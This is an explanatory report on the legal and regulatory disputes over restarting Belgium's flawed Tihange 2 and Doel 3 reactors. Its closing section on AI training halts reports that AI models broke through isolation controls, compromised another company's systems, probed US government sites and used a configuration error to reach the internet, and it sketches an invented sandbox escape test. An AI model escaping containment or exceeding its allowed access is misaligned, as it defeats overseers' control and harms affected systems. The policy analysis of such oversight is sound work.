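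The second ground was about who had the power to decide. Under Belgium's nuclear law of 1994, only "the King", meaning the federal government acting by royal decree, can license a nuclear power plant. Aachen argued that the flaws were so serious that the reactor no longer matched its licence, so the government had to confirm the licence again. It added that if the rules did let FANC decide, those rules were unlawful. It challenged a royal decree of November 2011 on nuclear safety because the decree delegated too much and because a caretaker government had adopted it.

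The state and Electrabel argued that the restart fell under ordinary supervision. Tihange 2 had held an operating licence of unlimited duration since 21 August 1980. Electrabel had stopped the reactor voluntarily, so nobody had suspended the licence, and the government's confirmation was required only before a new plant first started up. On this view, FANC had merely checked and approved the conclusions of Electrabel's internal safety department, as the general radiation protection rules provide, and the 2011 decree played no part.

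This reading fits the wording of the 1994 law, but the defence had weak points. FANC had announced in December 2012 that it would send a proposal to the political authorities, and Electrabel conceded in a footnote that the agency seemed at first to think the decision was for others to make. FANC named its legal basis in a letter that Electrabel had requested, dated 28 January 2016, ten weeks after the approval. The state also treated FANC's requirements inconsistently. Against the second ground, it argued that they were supervisory measures and not operating conditions, which only the government could set, but against the third it cited the 40-year age limit and the repeat inspections as proof that the permission was conditional.

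On its third ground, Aachen accused FANC of carelessness, citing oddities in the order of events. FANC had accepted Electrabel's method in July 2015, before the International Review Board issued its final report in August. It had signed its own final report on 12 November, four days before the date on AIB-Vinçotte's reports. The state replied that the board had already given its conclusions orally and that FANC had read AIB-Vinçotte's report on Tihange 2 before it sent the permission on 17 November. Electrabel added that a regulator may adapt a procedure it has designed for a single case.

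Aachen's more substantial complaint was that nobody knew why the VB395 samples had become so brittle. Electrabel answered, correctly, that absolute certainty does not exist in science, least of all in the nuclear field, but FANC had originally required certainty from Electrabel. Electrabel also wrote that all but one of the experts agreed that the reactor could restart without risk. The dissenter sat on the International Review Board, which FANC had not asked to judge whether the reactors were safe.

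In its fourth ground, Aachen relied on the rights to life and to respect for private life and the home in the European Convention on Human Rights. It also cited the *standstill* rule, which Belgian courts derive from the constitution and which prohibits authorities from significantly reducing environmental protection without a reason of public interest. Aachen argued that a running reactor is much more dangerous than one that has stopped.

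Electrabel replied that a city region has no home or private life, and that the correct baseline was the level of protection set by the regulations and the 1980 licence. Authorities grant an operating licence on the assumption that the reactor will run, so Aachen might have made a stronger case by comparing the flawed vessel with the sound one they assumed in 1980.

Electrabel argued that Belgium's need for electricity justified any reduction in protection. It warned of blackouts and wrote that keeping Tihange 2 shut would remove 2,014 megawatts from the grid. Nuclear Engineering International lists the reactor's capacity as 1,008 megawatts, so Electrabel seems to have counted Doel 3 as well.

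Aachen also argued that FANC should have postponed its decision under the precautionary principle, which applies when science cannot determine a serious risk with enough certainty. The state argued that the principle requires an authority to assess the risk, use the available science and act consistently, but does not forbid every activity that carries some risk.

Aachen based none of its four grounds on the Espoo Convention or the duty to carry out an environmental assessment, which would have given neighbours a formal role before the decision.

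### Dismissed as too late

The Council of State never ruled on these grounds. A claimant has 60 days to apply, and because FANC had neither published its letter nor sent it to Aachen, this period began when Aachen learned of the decision.

Aachen counted the 60-day period for its application from 7 December 2015, when the political groups in its assembly submitted a resolution against the restart. The last day was therefore 5 February 2016. But according to the resolution, the permission had come to light a few days earlier. The state argued that the application was late if Aachen had known of the permission even one day before the resolution. Electrabel presented an article about the permission that *Aachener Nachrichten* had put online on 17 November. Counted from that date, the period ended in mid-January.

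At the hearing in early November 2018, the judges discussed only whether the application had been filed in time, according to StädteRegion Aachen's *Sachstand „Dreiländer-Region gegen Tihange“*, a statement dated 13 December 2018. They dismissed it as out of time, citing information that had appeared in the media in November 2015. Etschenberg argued that the period should have started when the regional assembly decided to sue, on 10 December 2015. That rule would let an authority choose when its own deadline period began. Aachen's lawyers thought a further appeal to Belgium's Court of Cassation had no prospect of success.

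The case failed after almost three years, on a point that the state and Electrabel had raised by June 2016. Etschenberg still considered it worthwhile because it had helped its backers gain access in Brussels, Berlin and Luxembourg and build their alliance of towns and states.

### The civil case

Without waiting for that outcome, Aachen filed a second case in December 2016 with the Brussels Court of First Instance, against the Belgian state, FANC and Electrabel. Heuking Kühn Lüer Wojtek's *City Region Aachen and its partners file second lawsuit against Tihange* (2016) reports that the plaintiffs wanted Tihange 2 shut down at least until all doubts about its safety had been settled.

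In the second case, the cities of Maastricht in the Netherlands and Wiltz in Luxembourg joined the Aachen city region, together with two companies and nine individuals, including the leaders of the political groups in Aachen's assembly. The individuals' participation answered the objection that a public authority cannot itself suffer harm to its health or home. BRF reported that the case was mainly meant to show that people in the region were personally affected.

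The Belgian association Nucléaire Stop Kernenergie had already brought a similar case, asking the president of the same court to stop the reactor. It lost on 9 March 2016 and accepted the decision. Electrabel later cited that ruling to the Council of State as an answer to the question Aachen was raising.

The new plaintiffs argued that inspection methods available during construction could have revealed the cracks, and that the makers should never have used the steel. According to The Brussels Times, they also argued that nobody knew whether the cracks dated from manufacture or had formed in operation. In 2018 they added evidence that inspectors had found crumbling concrete and misplaced steel reinforcement in the reactor's safety bunkers. FANC had rated the problem at level 1 on the international scale for nuclear events, the lowest rating above zero. Etschenberg accepted that the new evidence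 would delay the case.

On 3 September 2020 the court ruled against the plaintiffs. Leo Tubbax, spokesman for Nucléaire Stop Kernenergie, told The Brussels Times that the court had found the claim "admissible but unfounded" and had followed FANC on the substance. Foreign plaintiffs could therefore get a hearing on the merits in Belgium. The German ministries had been right that the claim would fail, but it did not fail because of the plaintiffs' nationality.

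### What the plaintiffs had to prove

The arguments about manufacture were a poor basis for challenging the 2015 decision, because a flaw missed in the 1970s did not show that the vessel would break forty years later. FANC had also documented a conclusion on the origin of the flaws.

Electrabel had borne the burden of proof in FANC's review, but in court the plaintiffs had to prove that FANC had acted unlawfully or carelessly. Any doubt about the vessel therefore now worked against them.

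Belgian judges are also reluctant to replace an expert authority's judgement with their own. In the Council of State case, the state asked for *marginal* review, in which the court corrects only an obvious error of assessment. Civil courts ask whether a normally careful authority could have made the same decision. FANC had consulted several groups of experts and published most of their reports, which made its decision hard to attack under either test.

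It is unclear from Tubbax's comments how closely the Court of First Instance examined the technical evidence, but the result is consistent with restrained review. The RSK had weakened the plaintiffs' position in 2018 by settling most of its questions in Belgium's favour. A careful regulator could have found the evidence sufficient despite the RSK's remaining doubt.

### Two thirds of the reactor's remaining life

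The judgment came almost five years after FANC's approval. The Belgian Constitutional Court's *Entscheid Nr. 82/2017* (2017) quotes the law that required Tihange 2 to close on 1 February 2023. The table compares each step with the time between the approval and that date.

| Event | Date | Share of the remaining time used up |
|---|---|---|
| FANC announces its approval | 17 November 2015 | 0% |
| Application to the Council of State | 5 February 2016 | 3% |
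| Civil case filed | December 2016 | 15% |
| Council of State's dismissal made public | 13 December 2018 | 43% |
| Civil judgment | 3 September 2020 | 67% |

Even a victory in September 2020 would have shortened the reactor's life by at most 29 months, and an appeal could have taken up much of that time. Tubbax saw no need to appeal, since the court would probably have heard the case around the time the reactor closed. The plaintiffs' lawyers were less definite, announcing in Heuking Kühn Lüer Wojtek's *Tihange 2 nuclear power plant* that their clients would study the reasons for the judgment. Heuking's summary of the litigation, published eight weeks later, mentions no appeal.

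The lawyers also thought the legal pressure had very likely helped to prevent an extension beyond 2023. Tubbax likewise credited the opposition to nuclear power. Both had an interest in saying so, and a 2003 law had already set the closing date.

### When neighbours have a right to be consulted

The lawsuits challenged a decision that FANC had already made. Rules on environmental assessment can require a state to consult its neighbours before it decides.

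The main treaty is the Espoo Convention of 1991, which takes its name from the Finnish city where states signed it. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and the European Union are all parties. It covers a "proposed activity", meaning a new activity or a major change to an existing one that needs an authority's decision. Nuclear power stations are on its list. If such an activity is likely to cause significant harm across a border, the state where it takes place must:

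1. notify the affected states;
2. describe the likely effects and the reasonable alternatives in an assessment;
3. let the public in the affected areas comment, on terms equivalent to those for its own public;
4. consult the affected governments on how to reduce or avoid the harm;
5. take the results into account and send the neighbours its final decision with reasons.

After these steps, the state may still approve the activity over its neighbours' objections. The convention would mainly have changed when neighbours were consulted. The RSK's specialists reviewed each restart only after FANC had approved it, and people in Aachen or Maastricht had no formal opportunity to comment.

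The EU directive on environmental impact assessment has similar rules. An authority must assess a project that may have significant effects before approving it, and must involve other member states that the project may affect. The directive defines a project as construction work or another physical intervention in the surroundings. In a 2011 case about Brussels Airport, the EU Court of Justice held that renewing a permit is not a project if nothing physical changes on the site.

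Both sets of rules were too recent to cover the original licences. Belgium licensed Tihange 2 in 1980, and Doel 3 began supplying the grid in 1982. The first EU directive on environmental assessment dates from 1985. Neighbours could therefore claim a right to consultation only if the restart was a new project or a major change.

### The ruling on Doel 1 and 2

The closest precedent is a case about two older reactors, Doel 1 and Doel 2. In June 2015 the Belgian parliament postponed their closure by ten years, to 2025. Doel 1 had already reached its legal closing date that February and stopped producing electricity. Two environmental associations, Inter-Environnement Wallonie and Bond Beter Leefmilieu Vlaanderen, challenged the law in the Constitutional Court because parliament had passed it without any environmental assessment or public participation.

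In June 2017 the Constitutional Court referred eight questions to the EU Court of Justice. According to slides by Lavrysen, a Constitutional Court judge, the governments of Belgium, Germany, Austria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Portugal and the United Kingdom submitted views. The slides do not list the Netherlands, although Doel is about three kilometres from the Dutch border.

Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the EU court on the case, thought parliament should have ordered an assessment first. According to ClientEarth's *Advocate General recommends CJEU to correct its Environmental Impact Assessment case law*, Kokott relied heavily on the Espoo Convention and the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation and access to justice in environmental matters. She urged the court to overturn its earlier case law, under which extending a plant's lifetime did not require an assessment.

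The judges reached a similar but less far-reaching result on 29 July 2019, in case C-411/17. The ten-year extension required upgrades costing about €700 million, and the court treated the extension and the upgrades as a single project. It judged the risks comparable to those of first putting the plants into service. Belgium should therefore have assessed the project's environmental effects, including those on the Netherlands, before parliament passed the law. ClientEarth's *CJEU confirms that environmental impacts of life-time extensions must be assessed* (2019) notes that the duty also arises under the EU Habitats Directive.

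The court also considered whether a threat to the electricity supply could excuse the missing assessment, an issue Cenevska discusses in a commentary on the judgment. It allowed an exemption only if a shortage is reasonably probable and the project is too urgent to wait. Even then, the state must meet its duties towards affected neighbours.

However, the law did not lapse at once. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in its press release on the judgment, *The Belgian law extending the operating life of nuclear power stations* (2019), that a national court could provisionally keep the law's effects in place only if there was a "genuine and serious threat" to the electricity supply that Belgium could not avert by other means, such as imports. The exception could last only as long as Belgium strictly needed to carry out the missing assessment.

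The Belgian Constitutional Court's *Arrêt n° 34/2020* annulled the law on 5 March 2020 but kept its effects in place until the end of 2022 at the latest, to give parliament time to pass a new law after a proper assessment. The associations had won on the main legal question, but both reactors kept running.

### Was the 2015 restart a new project?

No court ruled on this question for Doel 3 and Tihange 2, but the Doel 1 and 2 case suggests that the neighbours would have struggled to win.

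| | Extension of Doel 1 and 2 | Restart of Doel 3 and Tihange 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Act of parliament | Approval by FANC |
| Legal closing date | Ten years later | Unchanged |
| Physical work | Upgrades costing about €700 million | Mainly inspections, tests and calculations; warmer emergency water at Doel 3 |
| Position before the decision | Doel 1 past its legal closing date; Doel 2 approaching it | Stopped by Electrabel, with the licences still in force |

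The EU court's reasoning depended on the extra years of operation and the building work. The restart involved neither, and re-analysing a steel vessel does not alter the site. The Espoo Convention's wording is broader, since a "major change" need not involve construction. In 2014 its members decided that it covered the continued operation of Ukraine's Rivne nuclear plant after its first licence had expired, but Tihange 2's licence had no expiry date.

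The neighbours could have argued that the change was in what people knew about the reactor. The authorities had licensed a sound vessel, but this one had flakes and fell short of the required quality. If the flaws increased the risk of an accident, people across the border faced a danger that nobody had considered in 1980. The rules exist to make authorities examine significant risks before they decide, which supports this argument.

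A full international consultation before each restart would be unworkable, because reactors stop often for refuelling, repairs and faults. A rule would have to separate routine restarts from those that follow a serious safety finding. Neither the convention nor the directive contains such a rule, and FANC in effect classed the restart as routine by describing it as supervision.

A neighbouring government could have tested the question directly by taking Belgium to the EU court. The Czech Republic took Poland there in 2021, after Poland extended a permit for the Turów coal mine near their border without an environmental assessment. The court ordered Poland to stop mining while the case was pending, but Poland did not comply, and the two countries later settled. Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg brought no such case over the Belgian restarts. Their case would have been weaker than the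 Czech one because FANC had not extended a permit.

### The Euratom directive and the Convention on Nuclear Safety

The EU's nuclear safety directive, adopted in 2009 under the Euratom Treaty and strengthened in 2014, requires each member state to have an independent regulator with the power to enforce safety rules. It makes the operator mainly responsible for safety and requires it to reassess each plant at least every ten years. The 2014 version also requires regulators to cooperate with those of nearby member states, for example by sharing information.

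The Euratom Nuclear Safety Directive's toughest safety objective, to prevent accidents and avoid large releases of radioactive material, applies in full only to plants first licensed for construction after August 2014. For older plants, it is a benchmark for reasonably practicable improvements. The national regulator therefore has to judge what is practicable at a reactor from the 1980s.

The directive also introduced joint reviews, in which member states examine the same technical subject at least every six years. The first began in 2017 and covered the ageing of nuclear plants, including their pressure vessels. Other countries' experts could question Belgium's approach and recommend improvements, but they could not order a shutdown.

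The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in Vienna in 1994, works in a similar way worldwide. Each member reports on its plants every three years and answers questions from the others at a review meeting. If a plant falls short, the state must urgently make all reasonably practicable improvements, and must plan to shut the plant down if these are not enough. The state may take energy needs and economic effects into account when timing the shutdown. The convention requires consultation with neighbours only about the site of a proposed plant. Neighbours of an existing plant are entitled to information for their emergency plans.

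Neither agreement gives a neighbour a veto, because both leave responsibility for safety with the state where the reactor stands. States joined on that basis, which also protects each state's own plants from a foreign veto. Germany would hardly have accepted a Belgian or French veto over its reactors. The drawback is that the state judging the risk also receives the electricity, while its neighbours share only the risk.

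Members of the convention discuss disputes among themselves, and no court decides them. Under the directive, the European Commission or another member state can sue a government that fails in its duties. BRF reported that Aachen planned to give the EU energy commissioner, Miguel Arias Cañete, a list of questions and to find out whether Belgium had broken European rules. Heuking's later summary mentions correspondence with the Commission but no result. To win in court, the Commission would have had to show that Belgium lacked a proper regulator or had neglected a required review. FANC had reviewed the two vessels for more than three years, so arguing that it had reached the wrong conclusion would not have been enough.

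## Closure in 2022 and 2023 and the later talk of reopening

Operators disconnected Doel 3 from the grid for the last time at 21:31 on 23 September 2022, about a week before its legal deadline. Tihange 2 followed at 22:45 on 31 January 2023, little more than an hour before its deadline, according to Engie Electrabel's *Shutdown of Doel 3 and Tihange 2*. Both reactors closed under the timetable in Belgium's 2003 phase-out law. No safety finding, court order or foreign request had forced either closure.

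### Seven closing dates, five of them moved

The law gave each of Belgium's seven reactors a closing date, normally forty years after it entered service. From that date the reactor could no longer produce electricity, according to a report by the Chambre des représentants de Belgique, the lower house of parliament. Parliament passed the law nine years before anyone found the flakes, so they did not influence the dates.

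However, the dates were not final. Parliament changed the law several times (World Nuclear News, *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended*, 2026).

| Reactor | Original closing date | Extension | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doel 1 | 2015 | 10 years | February 2025 |
| Tihange 1 | 2015 | 10 years | September 2025 |
| Doel 2 | 2015 | 10 years | December 2025 |
| Doel 3 | October 2022 | None | September 2022 |
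| Tihange 2 | February 2023 | None | January 2023 |
| Doel 4 | 2025 | 10 years | Due in 2035 |
| Tihange 3 | 2025 | 10 years | Due in 2035 |

The two reactors with flakes were the only ones that never got an extension. The reason could be the flakes, the protests from abroad or the timing.

### Did foreign pressure prevent an extension?

After the Brussels court dismissed their clients' case in September 2020, the lawyers at Heuking Kühn Lüer Wojtek credited the legal dispute and the protests with helping to end Tihange 2's operation on schedule. In their statement, they named no minister or official whom the lawsuit had influenced. Their claim of success was also premature, because the strongest push to keep the reactor open came two years later.

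In December 2021 the Belgian government confirmed that it would phase out nuclear power by 2025. Russia invaded Ukraine two months later and energy prices rose sharply. In March 2022 the government said it wanted to keep Doel 4 and Tihange 3 running until 2035. According to Publicnow (2022), prime minister Alexander De Croo said in July that the government had also asked the operator to keep Tihange 2 open "until the winter peak has passed".

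Tihange 2 was the reactor Aachen had challenged in court. De Croo's request for an extension suggests that foreign pressure had not made one politically impossible. Germany's position weakened further that autumn, when it decided to run three of its own reactors until April 2023, three and a half months longer than planned.

The operator turned De Croo down. FANC explained its own position at a parliamentary hearing that autumn, recorded in *Les défis actuels en matière de sûreté nucléaire* (Dierick, 2023). The government wanted to move the closure from 1 February to 31 March 2023, but Engie Electrabel had concluded that this was not feasible for safety, technical and organisational reasons. FANC added that nobody had planned for the delay, and that a sudden change would disrupt the staff and contractors on whom safety depends. It said it could not allow the delay under those conditions,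 and took a similar view of a proposal to "freeze" Doel 3 instead of preparing it for dismantling.

FANC objected to the lack of preparation, not to the flakes. Two extra months of operation would hardly have affected the steel, adding about 0.4% to forty years of neutron exposure and raising the predicted RTNDT by a fraction of a degree.

A ten-year extension would have been a different matter. If exposure had continued at the same rate, Tihange 2's vessel would have received about 8.4 × 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre after fifty years:

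6.7 × 10¹⁹ × 50 ÷ 40 ≈ 8.4 × 10¹⁹

The tests on VB395 had stopped at a fluence of 7.0 × 10¹⁹. In Electrabel's formula, the radiation shifts grow with fluence to the power of 0.59, so they would have risen by about 14%. That is at least 11°C if the steel's RTNDT when new was zero or below, and the vessel had only 15.7°C left before the American limit. The vessel might still have passed, because the fracture calculation showed a much larger margin. But Electrabel would have needed new irradiation tests and a new safety case, which the other reactors did not need.

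There was no time for that in 2022. FANC told the hearing that a long extension requires a change in the law, the operator's consent and FANC's own approval, and that preparation takes several years. FANC and the operator had begun preparing for a possible extension in 2018. Engie Electrabel then asked the government to decide by the end of 2020. When no decision came, the company moved its engineers to closure and dismantling, and nobody prepared an extension in 2021. FANC said the lost time could not be made up even for Doel 4 and Tihange 3, which had three more years to run.

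The law and the lack of preparation for an extension are enough to explain why both reactors closed. Foreign pressure may have mattered earlier, when the government and the operator considered which reactors were worth extending. But they chose the two youngest, an obvious choice even without protests from Aachen. The lawyers' claim is possible, but there is little evidence for it. The flakes are a more plausible additional reason, because they would have made an extension slower and more expensive.

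### Closed but still intact

The argument in Belgium continued after the closures. Mark Nelson, a nuclear advocate and consultant, called the loss of Doel 3 during an energy crisis "grotesque" and said it had supplied 10% of the country's electricity. That autumn the Association Vinçotte Nuclear, which had inspected the Belgian plants until 2008, asked FANC to urgently inspect Doel 3 with public prosecutors present. The association feared "irreversible actions" that the operating licence did not allow, according to The Brussels Times' *Nuclear watchdog association calls for urgent inspection of Doel 3*.

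FANC responded to such concerns by saying that closure has several phases. In the first few years, the operator removes the fuel, cleans the pipes and shuts down systems it no longer needs, all under the existing operating licence. Dismantling the plant requires a separate licence. FANC also proposed adding "hold points" to Doel 3's licence, which are steps the operator may not begin without FANC's specific permission. These defined FANC's control more precisely than its published conditions for the 2013 and 2015 restarts, which had not specified which test results would require a stop.

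At the hearing, the MP Marie-Christine Marghem suggested a "post mortem" of the flakes. It could show whether they had ever been a real problem, and help the owners of other reactors with vessels forged by the same supplier in the same period.

Dismantling would have provided the steel for this. Engie Electrabel planned to start in 2026, first removing the parts inside the reactor vessel and then sawing its 20-centimetre walls into pieces.

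### The repeal of the phase-out and the purchase talks

A new coalition took office in February 2025 and said it wanted to run Doel 4 and Tihange 3 for ten years beyond 2035. In May parliament voted by a large majority to repeal the phase-out law, including its ban on new reactors. In a presentation to the other members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, FANC (2026) said the government was aiming for 4 gigawatts of nuclear power from existing and new reactors.

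Only Doel 4 and Tihange 3 are still running, and they provide about half of that. Doel 3 and Tihange 2 had a combined capacity of 2,014 megawatts, so in theory they would fill the gap. But the government first turned to Tihange 1. In autumn 2025 it asked Engie not to take any irreversible steps there, and Engie replied that an extension was "not an option", according to The Brussels Times' *Doel 4 nuclear reactor officially reconnected to Belgium's electricity grid*.

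In late April 2026 the government signed a letter of intent with Engie to buy the plants, covering all seven reactors, their staff and the cost of dismantling them. The letter does not bind either side to a sale. In the meantime Engie suspended all dismantling "to ensure that all options remain available to the Belgian State", as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Belgian government in talks to take over nuclear power plants*.

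| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Late April 2026 | Letter of intent; the parties aim to agree on the main terms by 1 October |
| Autumn 2026 | They move the target date to 4 November |
| Early November 2026 | They move it to 12 December |
| 8 December 2026 | The energy minister says he cannot guarantee an agreement by that date |

The main obstacle is the price. In November the government and Engie reported progress but also "significant differences", particularly over the valuation. The government was also drafting a law that would let it nationalise the plants if the talks failed, according to Haberler's *Belçika, Engie ile anlaşmazsa nükleer santralleri millileştirecek* (2026). Engie could then challenge the price in court.

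Energy minister Mathieu Bihet told a parliamentary committee on 8 December that the 12th was a target, not a fixed deadline, and that the letter of intent allowed the timetable to change. The Brussels Times' *Nuclear power plants acquisition deadline likely to be postponed again* (2026) reports that no agreement had been reached by then.

At least six parties, including the town of Huy and pro-nuclear groups, challenged Electrabel's permit to demolish two cooling towers at Tihange, which left the decision to the Walloon planning minister. The challenge suspended the permit, according to The Brussels Times' *Legal challenge brings restarting one of Belgium's oldest nuclear reactors back* (2026). Aachen's 2016 application, by contrast, had not interrupted the reactor's operation.

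### The samples from the vessels

The halt to dismantling may have come too late for Doel 3 and Tihange 2. In the winter of 2024–2025 Engie took steel samples from both reactor vessels to measure their radioactivity and classify the future waste. The newspaper La Libre Belgique reported that the sampling had made the vessels unusable, so neither reactor could restart without a new vessel. Nobody has ever replaced a reactor vessel. The Brussels Times relayed the report on 11 September 2026 in *Reactors in Doel and Tihange unlikely to be restarted after vessel sampling*. Engie pointed out that it had taken the samples before the purchase talks began.

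Bihet's office replied that it was still assessing the condition of each reactor, including whether an extension would be technically possible and worth the money. On 22 September Bihet disputed in parliament that the two reactors were lost. He said his ministry had learned the details of Engie's sampling only in mid-June, according to Business AM's *Minister Bihet zegt dat Doel 3 en Tihange 2 mogelijk toch opnieuw* (2026). By then the government had been negotiating for well over a month to buy reactors, including these two.

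FANC did not confirm that the vessels were unusable. Its spokeswoman, Ines Venneman, said workers had drilled into the shielding around the vessel and scraped off steel fragments a few micrometres in size, according to Aktualnosci.be's *Pobrano próbki ze zbiorników reaktorów Doel 3 i Tihange 2* (2026). The operation she described was much smaller than reports of "destructive" sampling suggest. Venneman said only further studies could show whether the reactors were still usable, and noted that the vessels also had hydrogen flakes.

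If her description is accurate, the loss of so little steel seems unlikely to ruin a wall 20 centimetres thick by itself. But an operator would still have to prove that the drilling and scraping had done no harm, in addition to everything it would have to prove about the flakes. FANC's 2015 approval covered operation only until the reactors were forty years old, and both are now older than that.

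### Could the samples settle the old questions?

During the safety review, Electrabel had no flaked steel from the vessels themselves and had to test other forgings. The fragments are probably of little use for testing the vessels' flaked steel. An average flake is 12 to 16 millimetres long, thousands of times the size of the fragments, and a standard bar for the Charpy test is 55 millimetres long. The drilling through the shielding also suggests that the fragments came from the outside of the wall, while the largest flakes lie 40 to 60 millimetres from the inside.

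The fragments might show how much phosphorus or copper the steel contains at the surface, but they would show little about the thin, impure streaks where the flakes formed.

Engie, FANC and the waste agency NIRAS have described the samples only as part of the inventory for dismantling. None of them appears to have announced tests of the flakes or the steel's toughness.

Larger pieces could answer most of the questions the reviewers left open. Metallurgists could cut through real flakes and look for the smooth rims that growth in service should leave. They could also break irradiated steel from Doel 3's lower core shell, which Electrabel never tested, and compare the result with the prediction based on VB395. This comparison would be the first direct test of whether the 2015 formula was conservative enough.

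Cutting up a reactor vessel would rule out using it again, so samples cannot be cut from its wall for testing while dismantling is suspended. If the government decided to reopen either reactor, it would again have to judge the flaked steel largely from other forgings, inspections and calculations.

### The neighbours in 2026

No neighbouring government appears to have responded publicly to the possible return of Doel 3 or Tihange 2 by early December 2026. German newspapers have covered it. On 7 December, *Atomkraft*, in the Stuttgarter Zeitung, called Belgium's change of course risky and reported that critics feared for safety and billions in public money.

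The governments may see no need to act yet, since Belgium has neither bought the reactors nor proposed a date for reopening them. They would have a stronger legal position than in 2015. The EU Court of Justice's 2019 ruling on Doel 1 and 2 depended on the combination of extra years of operation and major building work. Reopening Doel 3 or Tihange 2 would almost certainly involve both, so Belgium would probably have to consult its neighbours before deciding.

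A state purchase would also make the Belgian state the owner of the reactors, while FANC, a federal agency, would decide whether they were safe to run. In 2015 a private company had to convince FANC of their safety. EU law already requires the regulator to be independent, but neighbours who doubted FANC's judgement in 2015 would have more reason to ask for evidence they could check themselves.

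## Handling a dispute when a country resumes halted AI work

An AI training run is the computation, often lasting months, that produces a model. A developer may stop a run after an alarming test result, then resume it sooner than other countries think it should. No government appears to have contested such a restart yet. But OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, halted and resumed its most advanced training in 2026, and companies and lawmakers have since proposed rules for when such work should stop.

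### OpenAI's halts in 2026

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down that summer. During internal security tests, its models broke through the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Testers had reduced the models' safeguards to see what they could do, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The company also suspected that Astra, a model still in development, had dangerous hacking skills, and said it "cannot rule out" this, Constantin (2026) reported on 7 August in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*.

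OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, set out plans to secure the company's research environments and monitor more of the written reasoning that models produce as they work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* followed on 1 September. By then the company believed Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That put Astra above the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's rules, which required stronger safeguards.

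On 25 September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had acted unexpectedly on US government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Training resumed about four weeks later, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

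An outsider could not have checked that decision, because OpenAI's condition included no test or number and the company judged whether it had been met. Press accounts also differ on what went wrong. Condon linked the halt to the government websites, while Reuters linked it to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The accounts are also vague about the previous halt. Condon dates it to July, while *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported it as news in mid-August.

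Electrabel also stopped its reactors itself in 2014, but it needed FANC's approval to restart them. The reports on OpenAI mention no authority whose approval the company needed.

### Who could lift a halt under the current proposals

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI more capable than people) may exceed human ability. The limits could rise over time, but before passing each one a developer would have to demonstrate "that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). The developer would bear the burden of proof, as FANC required of Electrabel. However, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit,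 who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes thought it amounted to "no limits". That is harsh, since developers could still agree on the missing parts, but for now nobody could use the proposal to contest a restart.

The same day, Dario Amodei, head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for US legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Under this outline, the government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

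Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. It also postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). A waiting period gives people time to run tests, but it ends on a fixed date, so work can resume even if the tests went badly, unless the law also requires a pass.

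Three bills in the US Congress, the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three has become law. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and could pass a bill, but the White House might resist it, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

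An earlier draft bill from Anthropic, leaked in October, shows how much the burden of proof matters. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. A regulator with doubts but no such evidence would have had to let work continue, whereas FANC could keep the reactors shut because of doubt alone. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to revise it.

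In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves".

Fewer arrangements exist between states. Amodei mentions a new hotline on which the United States and China can report AI incidents. Condon reported that Trump also agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, but then told journalists that the US would not be "putting on brakes". In 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, proposed a stricter arrangement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial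 Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and track AI chips to verify compliance. No government has adopted the proposal.

| Proposal or arrangement | Who could lift a halt | Would another state be heard? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Not specified | No role described |
| Amodei's outline | Presumably the US government | None of the five headings mentions other states |
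| The three US bills | Presumably the new regulator | No role reported |
| White House accord | The company | No role reported |
| US–China hotline | Whoever ordered the halt | It could learn of an incident, but has no reported power to delay a restart |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Presumably the member states together | Yes, if it is a member |

Only the draft agreement would give another state a say, and it is the furthest from adoption. A dispute procedure therefore has to work between states that each make their own final decision.

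### A hypothetical halt

The following case and its numbers are invented. A developer in a country called Northland is 60 days into a 120-day training run. Its licence requires regular escape tests. The testers put the model in a sealed computing environment (a sandbox), give it a task and record whether it gets out without permission. They do this 1,000 times. If they count more than 20 escapes, the developer must stop training.

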